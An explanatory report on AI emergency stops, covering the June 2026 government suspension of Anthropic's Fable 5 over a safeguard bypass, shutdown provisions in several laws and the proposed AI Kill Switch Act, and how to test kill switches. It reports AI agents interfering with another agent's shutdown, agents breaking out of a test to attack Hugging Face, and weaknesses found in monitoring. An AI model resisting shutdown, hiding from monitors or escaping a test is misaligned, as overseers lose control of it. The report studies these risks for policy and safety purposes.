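Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same model underneath. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

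On the evening of 11 June, Amazon contacted officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

| 12 June 2026, Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, without success |
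| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| About 10:00 pm | Users lose access to Fable |

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it required Anthropic to have a licence before exporting, re-exporting or domestically transferring either model, with financial and civil penalties for disobeying. The requirement covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own employees.

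### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people can open an account without stating their nationality and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. It adds that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad.

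Even a perfect nationality check would have helped only some customers. If the shoe shop is in Britain, it would have lost Fable with or without the check. The lack of a check extended the ban from foreigners to everyone, but the ban on foreigners was already very broad.

The order also targeted users by nationality, although the reported danger came from one kind of request, for finding and exploiting flaws in software. A French user asking for help with a letter posed no such danger, and an American hacker could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Restricting the dangerous requests would have addressed the problem more directly.

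The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but the company would have to collect identity documents from many people. They would also make it easier for a government to order the exclusion of one nationality, because the order would disrupt fewer people. Being readier to order a small stop is useful within a company but more worrying in a government.

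### What the bypass could do

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government presented its evidence only verbally.

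David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a much graver account. He linked the bypass to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

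Anthropic added in a later post that Fable had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but that every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

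Much of this evidence comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison tests and gave Moussouris the report. But as Perez notes, the government has disclosed no specific finding to counter it. Based on the public evidence, the bypass looks like a weak reason to withdraw a model from everyone.

The officials' caution is easier to understand, because they had less than a day to judge a report about a model they considered more dangerous than any other on the market. A small gap in such a model's safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for its own training runs reflects the same caution. But a pause in training mostly affects the company that orders it, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

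### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security, the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein believes this letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the approach unprecedented.

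Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from only certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable only sends questions and receives answers, while the weights, the numbers that make the model work, stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein notes that this is why the House of Representatives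 passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

The government could reply that some answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building a hacking tool. It could also argue that foreign companies might copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay finds these arguments weak in this case because the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any particular kind of answer, and because the department has previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

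Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, though its reach was uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

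Anthropic says the new filter it trained in the meantime blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The filter is a function-level stop, and it works without anyone knowing a user's nationality. It took more than two weeks because Anthropic had to train and test it. A cruder version might have been ready much sooner. Fable already sent some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request to inspect or repair code there too. Programmers would have lost a main reason for using Fable, but everyone else could have kept using it. Officials might have rejected this plan on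 the Friday morning, and once the letter arrived, the plan would no longer have been enough to comply with it.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious bypasses quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score how serious a bypass is. The proposed criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. If weaker models can do the same thing, the bypass scores low on the first criterion. An agreed score would have given both sides something more specific to argue about on 12 June, but it wouldn't determine who may order a stop.

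### What the laws require

The June order relied on export law because the United States has no general law for stopping AI systems. Such laws are rare elsewhere too. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stop requirement. Perez counts a requirement if it allows public authorities to order a halt, obliges companies to carry one out, or obliges them to build in the ability to halt. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

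Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one law would change the proportion from seven of 40 to seven of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, so it understates how many AI systems a public authority can stop.

Of the seven, only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The table compares their main provisions with the voluntary advice in MANAGE 2.4, part of NIST's risk framework.

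| Provision | What stops | Who decides | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk system, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | The person whom the operator assigns to oversee it | The overseer judges | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The operator's use of a high-risk system | The operator | It has reason to think that use may be risky even when it follows the instructions | The same dates |
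| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The supply of a general-purpose model, which the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | 2 August 2026 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The system, through an "emergency shutdown" | The head of any central government agency | Someone's life or body is in imminent danger | Already in force; the article dates from 2020 |
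| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The system, which the company must repair, suspend or recall | The developer and provider, or a state agency | A serious incident occurs | 1 March 2026 |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | The system, which people override, disengage or deactivate | The organisation | Its performance or results don't match its intended use | Voluntary |

Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply first to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The EU's stop button requirement therefore doesn't apply yet. It will probably never apply to the shoe shop, because answering questions about shoes and paying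 refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The operator's duty under Article 26(5) is also weak in practice, because the operator has to notice that a system may be dangerous even when people use it as instructed, but the provider writes the instructions and knows far more about the system. No public authority may press the Article 14 stop button itself. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply, which is far too slow for an agent that is paying out money.

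Article 93 gives the Commission a stronger power, which is to order a provider to withdraw its model. The Act calls this order a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission made the shop's provider withdraw its model, the shop would lose its agent even if the agent had never paid a false refund.

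Korea's law lets many officials request a shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't require the company to build a way to shut the system down, and the science minister can only recommend it. Vietnam's law requires the company to act and lets the state step in when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete arrangement among the national laws.

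None of these provisions sets out how to choose between disabling one function and stopping the whole system. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closest, but they let the provider choose between limiting functions and stopping the service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. In the text that Lieu published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a large AI company would have to maintain the ability to take four measures:

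- stop inference, so that the model no longer produces answers
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as risky
- shut the system down.

The third measure is the only narrow one that the bill guarantees. A provider could use it to cut off the shop alone or, perhaps, to block refund requests of a certain kind. Disabling a single capability is one of several further measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring, along with slowing the system down and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

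The bill's duties apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. They apply only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It isn't clear whether the $500 million must come from one model or can come from all the company's large models together. If it must come from one model, a model released this year would be exempt because it earned nothing last year. The Secretary would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and could close this gap.

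**What triggers an order.** The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means any of the following, outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
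- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second trigger requires any damage. Agents fairly often drift from their tasks, so the fourth trigger could cover many minor failures. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and much would depend on how officials interpreted "proportionate".

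TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that they cited the events of 12 June. The bill's text fits neither case well. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out, so lawyers could argue over whether the attack happened "outside" structured testing. In the Fable case, the government had a report of a possible bypass, which doesn't seem to be a covered incident, so the bill probably wouldn't have allowed the government to order the withdrawal.

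After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recorded about its operation). It would also have to tell operators and users, where practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Separately, the company would have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

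The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find the fine cheaper than shutting down. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

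According to PolicyRisk, the bill had eleven cosponsors by 5 October, nine Democrats and two Republicans, and the House had not held a recorded vote on it. The Indian Express reported in September that California's governor had asked experts to study a kill switch.

### Should governments have this power?

A press release from Rep. Lieu's office quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. A company also earns money while its system runs, and other people may suffer most of the harm. Hugging Face had no say when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the warning of 27 June, and an outside authority might have stopped it.

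The authority would first have had to know about the warning. If the Kill Switch Act had been in force and had covered the test, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, three days after the attack on Hugging Face began, to report it. California's law and, from January 2027, New York's require disclosure within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law gives the officials who receive the report any power to stop the system.

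Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. In its protest against the June order, it asked for a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

A mistaken order could do serious harm because many organisations may depend on the same model. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken one could last a week before anyone ruled on it. Suppose 100,000 businesses each lost £150 an hour, as the shoe shop does. A week-long stop would cost them about £2.5 billion, far more than the $100 million of damage that can trigger an order. Many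 would switch to another model before then, but some couldn't. The bill gives only the company under the order a right to appeal, so a hospital that relied on the model would depend on its provider to object.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. This would make a mistaken order less harmful and would help just as much if a model failed on its own.

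Political misuse is harder to prevent. The June order targeted a company already in conflict with the administration. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Someone familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would avoid crossing the White House. None of this proves the motive was political, and an official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. But the government did not have to publish its evidence or apply a stated standard, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a security decision from a punishment.

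Better rules could reduce both dangers. Perez proposes that an emergency order should name the activity it stops, give reasons, disturb other users as little as possible, and expire after a short time unless the government shows that it is still necessary. The order should also state what the company must do before restarting and who will certify that it has done it. The Kill Switch Act provides a review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting. An expiry date seems the most valuable addition, because officials would have to justify keeping a stop in place after the initial alarm had passed.

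### When the supplier decides

A provider can also cut off a customer without a government order, for example for breaking the provider's terms of use. Sometimes the law requires a provider to do this. Under California's AI Transparency Act, certain providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but other customers keep their access.

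Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models promise to restrict or withdraw a model, as necessary, if they can't show that its most serious risks are acceptable. The provider makes that judgement itself, and its customers have no say in it.

A provider can also refuse particular uses from the start. According to Bove, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was still challenging the label in court in June, and Rozenshtein considers the label's legal basis dubious.

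If a company believes its model is too unreliable to control weapons, withholding only that use is sensible. But a military that builds its operations around a model has good reason to worry if a private company can decide how the model is used. The department could reasonably respond by choosing another supplier. Labelling the original supplier a security risk goes further, because it may discourage other customers and make the next supplier afraid to refuse anything.

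The shoe shop has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, but it can still read its contract before a problem arises. It should find out whether the provider can block one kind of request without closing the whole account, how much warning the provider will give, and whether someone will answer an appeal at the weekend. If a fraud filter wrongly flags the shop's refund requests as an attack, those details will determine whether the shop is unable to process refunds for an hour or loses the whole agent until Monday.

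## How to test a stop before it is needed

Cloudflare screens the traffic to its customers' websites and passes it on. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch to turn off one small set of rules, and many of those websites stopped working (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually raising how much of each request the firewall could hold for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so the engineers used the kill switch to disable its test rules.

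Staff had used this switch several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But the rule they were disabling had the action "execute", which runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The program correctly skipped the rule. Then, because of a mistake that had been in the code for many years, it looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none, and returned an error to the visitor instead of the website.

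The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was flowing again a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so most of the outage fell between the alerts and the reversal. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, Cloudflare admits that its own security controls had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

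The kill switch did stop the rule, and it had worked before, but those successes were little evidence of how it would behave on a kind of rule nobody had tried it on. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a reliability blog, still strongly favours kill switches, because engineers need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly. That seems right, and it is a reason to test the switches more thoroughly.

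Cloudflare already released new software in stages, but it sent settings changes, including this one, everywhere within seconds. In 2026 it reported that most settings changes now go out gradually too, and are reversed automatically if something breaks. An emergency stop can't always wait for a gradual release. The shoe shop could apply a stop to one copy of its program, check for 30 seconds that nothing else has broken, and then apply it to the rest. That delay would cost £5 with false refunds at £600 an hour, but at Knight Capital it would have cost about $5 million.

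### From a wiring check to live service

The easiest test is to check that the switch is connected. The shop's manager logs in to the control page and sends a test signal, which every copy of the program should acknowledge without stopping. Staff can find an expired password this way, or a copy of the program that doesn't receive the signal, but they can't find out whether refunds would stop. Cloudflare's switch would have passed this test, because the signal arrived and the program acted on it.

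A rehearsal on paper tests the people involved. Someone describes an invented emergency, and the staff explain what they would do and in what order. The shop might discover that the manager and the bookkeeper each expect the other to decide, or that nobody has the payment company's weekend number. Governments can rehearse this way too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which participants played senior national security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

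A paper exercise is limited because it assumes every switch works. A support worker can say "I revoke the credential" in three seconds, but actually revoking it may take an hour. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when staff last did it "for real rather than on paper".

Next, staff can test the stop on a copy of the agent that has fictional customers and no access to real accounts. They can interrupt it halfway through a refund, repeat the test hundreds of times and break things without hurting anyone. Cloudflare could have found its error this way, but only by trying the switch on an "execute" rule in the older version of its software. The newer version, rewritten in another programming language, didn't have the fault, so a test copy that used only that version would have passed.

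A copy is also a good place to test stopping several agents at once. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, researchers tested 17 AI models in September 2026 to see whether one agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. Agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs. The setting was artificial, so these percentages don't predict what agents will do in a shop, but they are a good reason to leave the helper agents running when staff test the stop on the main one.

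Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* also recommends testing agents as a team. It would give agents no access to any system until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Relying on agents to obey is unwise, but the article's "stand-down drill" also requires the organisation to check that the agents can no longer reach its systems and are no longer doing anything.

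Even a careful test copy leaves out whatever staff have forgotten, such as the second program that answers messages overnight. The payment company's practice system may cancel a request that its real system would pay. The shop has to stop something in live service to find problems like these. It could send one chat in twenty to a separate group of agents with its own credential, then stop that group on a quiet morning. According to TechTarget, there is a strong case for regular drills in production, using different failures, to measure the response time and confirm that the credentials no longer work.

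A small live test still can't show what happens at full load. Two members of staff may easily handle one chat in twenty but be overwhelmed by all of them. When Google's services came back in June 2025, so many programs restarted together that they overloaded the database. The shop should therefore sometimes stop the whole agent, perhaps for 20 minutes, which would cost about £50 in lost sales. But a hospital would need the fallback running before such a test began, and someone ready to end the test at once.

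### A full drill for the refund agent

Suppose the shop holds its drill on a Saturday night, and only the bookkeeper and one engineer know when it will start. Invented customers ask for a refund every 30 seconds. Each refund is a real £1 payment to a staff member's card, so the drill uses the real payment company and the shop can get its money back. Before the refund alarm goes off, the engineer makes sure that some refunds are waiting in the shop's own queue, that the payment company has accepted others, and that the overnight copy is running.

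The support worker on duty has to notice the refund problem, decide what to do and turn off refunds. Once refunds are off, the engineer announces that the agent has begun giving away vouchers as well. Staff then have to shut down the whole agent in the planned order and send customers to the human queue. The drill ends only when the agent is back in service after the usual checks.

The shop takes five measurements. The results here are invented.

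| Measure | How the shop takes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to decision | Until someone with the authority orders the first stop | 14 minutes |
| Time from decision to last action | Until the last refund in the payment company's records | 7 minutes |
| Actions completed after the stop | Refunds that the payment company paid after the order | 9 |
| Functions wrongly stopped | Staff try everything that should still work | 1, the staff's own refund screen |
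| Time to restore | From approval of the restart until every function works | 50 minutes |

In a real emergency costing the shop £600 an hour, it would have lost £210 in the 21 minutes from the alarm to the last refund, including £140 before anyone decided to act. A clearer rule about when to stop would therefore help the shop more than a faster switch.

The nine late refunds need separate explanations. Perhaps the payment company had already accepted five of them, and the other four came from the overnight copy, which nobody had connected to the switch. The staff's refund screen also went off, because it shares the agent's credential. A manager who checked only whether the refunds stopped would have missed this and called the drill a success.

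Staff should take the second and third measurements from the payment company's records, not from the shop's own control page, and keep watching until the agent's last access token has expired.

Later drills should remove something staff rely on, such as a manager who answers the phone or a working login service. During an outage in November 2025, Cloudflare customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach its control page, because the login process depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed. The company has since built backup ways for its staff to get into 18 important services. It practised with small teams first, then held a drill for more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

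An unannounced drill gives more realistic stopping times than one everybody has prepared for, but it can also frighten people or lead them to do something drastic. The shop should probably announce the first few drills.

### How often to test

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant can stick without anyone noticing, because a stuck valve looks the same as a working one until someone needs to close it. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, periodic tests that exercise a safety function to find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They use a simple approximation to choose how often:

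average chance of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A stop fails on demand if it doesn't work when somebody uses it. The chance of this is close to zero just after a successful test, then rises until just before the next one, when it is about the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. An emergency can come at any point between tests, so the average chance of failure is half that final value.

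Suppose the shop's stop has a hidden failure once every two years on average, or 0.5 a year. With yearly tests, the approximation gives a 25% chance that the stop won't work when the shop needs it. The exact figure is 21%. The approximation is too high because it counts further failures of a stop that is already broken. With monthly tests, the chance is about 2%.

Monthly tests look worthwhile for the shop. If each test takes the agent offline for 20 minutes, twelve a year cost £600, which is £550 more than a single yearly test. If the shop needs its stop once a year and loses £8,000 when the stop fails, testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the expected loss from about £1,700 a year to about £165.

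The formula assumes that each test would find any hidden failure. Suppose the monthly test finds only four out of five kinds, and the shop goes three years without a more thorough one. The failures it misses would build up, and the average chance of failure over the three years would be about 15%, not 2%. Testing every week would barely lower this, so the shop would do better to make the test more realistic.

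The formula also assumes that failures arrive at random over time, which fits valves better than software. Some software stops do fail that way, for instance when a password expires or the only person who knew the procedure leaves. More often, a stop fails because somebody changes the system, such as an engineer who gives the agent a new tool that the switch doesn't cover or moves refunds to a different credential. If the next test is four weeks after such a change, the shop has no working stop for those four weeks, regardless of the yearly average.

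The shop should also test the stop after every change to the program, its instructions, its tools or its model. Most of these tests can run automatically on a copy before each release. Knight Capital didn't retest in 2005 after moving the code that made Power Peg stop, and the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

Cloudflare's error was of a different kind. It had existed for years, and monthly tests on ordinary rules would never have found it. The team needed a list of everything the switch was meant to stop, with the date someone last tested the switch on each item.

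Even dozens of successful drills in a row can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent. If a stop fails 5% of the time, the chance that it works in 60 drills in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. After 60 perfect drills, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. At one drill a month, that would take five years, and by then the agent would have changed so much that the early results would be weak evidence. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, the shop would need about 300 successes in a row. It could run that many drills in an afternoon on a copy, but the result would apply only to the copy.

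### One path or 1,024 combinations

A full shutdown has a single path to test, because everything goes off. Ten independent switches, each on or off, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. At ten minutes each, staff would need about a week of round-the-clock testing to try them all, and they would have to start again after the next change to the system.

Testers don't have to try every combination of switches to find the simpler faults, many of which depend on the settings of only one or two switches. For example, turning off order lookups might break refunds because the program needs the order number to issue them. Testers look for such faults with pairwise tests, a small set that covers all four on/off combinations of every pair of switches. For ten switches, six tests are enough.

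| Test | Switches turned off |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each switch is off in three of the last five tests. Three plus three is more than five, so any two switches are both off in at least one test. No two switches are off in the same three tests, so each is sometimes off while the other is on. Both are on in the first test.

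But none of the six tests turns off exactly one switch, which is what staff would do most often. The shop should also test each switch alone, and then all ten together. Those eleven tests cover every pair too, but they turn two switches off together only when the other eight are off too, which can hide a fault. For example, if refunds and order lookups are off but the chat is open, the agent may invent an order number, and staff won't see this with the chat closed. It seems sensible to run the eleven tests and then add tests 2 to 6, which makes 16.

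Pairwise tests can miss any fault that needs three settings at once. Three switches have eight possible combinations, so six tests must leave out at least two. In the table, A, F and J are never all off together. Cloudflare's outage depended on three conditions: the kill switch on an "execute" rule, the older software, and a standard package of rules that only some customers used. Tests that covered every pair of these could still have missed the fault, and they could not have caught it unless someone had listed the software version as a setting.

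The order and timing of the switches also matter. Turning off refunds before the queue may leave a payment half finished, while turning off the queue first would not. An AI model can answer the same message differently each time, so one successful test of a combination of switches doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way again.

A full shutdown is easier to test than ten separate switches, but not 1,024 times easier, because it still has to work when the agent is idle, busy or halfway through a payment. Testing it in live service also disrupts every customer, whereas staff can turn off refunds for ten minutes without most people noticing. The number of combinations is a reason not to build ten switches. With three, one for each of its agent's functions, the shop has only eight combinations and can test them all.

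### What companies have shown in public

Very little is public about whether AI companies rehearse their stops, and almost nothing about how the rehearsals went.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, said that the company's safety advisory group would call for drills at least once a year. Staff would practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies and build "muscle memory". The company also promised independent audits of its risk evaluations and the related safeguards, but not of the drills. A new *Preparedness Framework* replaced the beta version in April 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of any drill.

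Anthropic made a more specific promise in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It would run exercises for several kinds of incident, including a severe weakness in a released model that forced the company to restrict access. It would also pay for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could have confirmed that an exercise took place without judging whether the stop worked. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the 2026 version provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Again, no exercise results seem to be public.

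Outsiders have tested how well companies detect trouble, the step before a stop. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. In Anthropic's own tests with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half in all ten trials and reliably detected only eight. These results don't show how long Anthropic would take to halt an agent after an alarm.

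The best public evidence about how well stops work comes from real emergencies. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, users lost access about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, though some of that time was presumably spent deciding how to comply. In September, OpenAI discovered that a training run had not stopped automatically as expected. A drill could have exposed that fault beforehand.

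California's order of September 2026 asks for advice on emergency shutoffs that independent bodies would check continually for effectiveness. An opinion article in Gulf News proposes that such checks also cover staff, including whether they can find a problem, contain it and restore the service safely. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every site where someone can halt an agent, with enforceable access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. Perez also notes that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive agreed to do the same. That proposal was about the pace of AI development, but evaluators already working inside a company would be well placed to observe a shutdown drill.

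Outsiders could check part of a provider's stop without special access by sending questions to a public model throughout an announced drill and recording when the last answer arrived. They couldn't see copies that the company runs internally, and in July OpenAI itself took ten days to find one of those. To check internal copies, an evaluator would need the company's records of its running models, and preferably the right to choose the hour of the drill. The company could then publish the five measurements and any failures, but withhold details that would help someone attack the switch.
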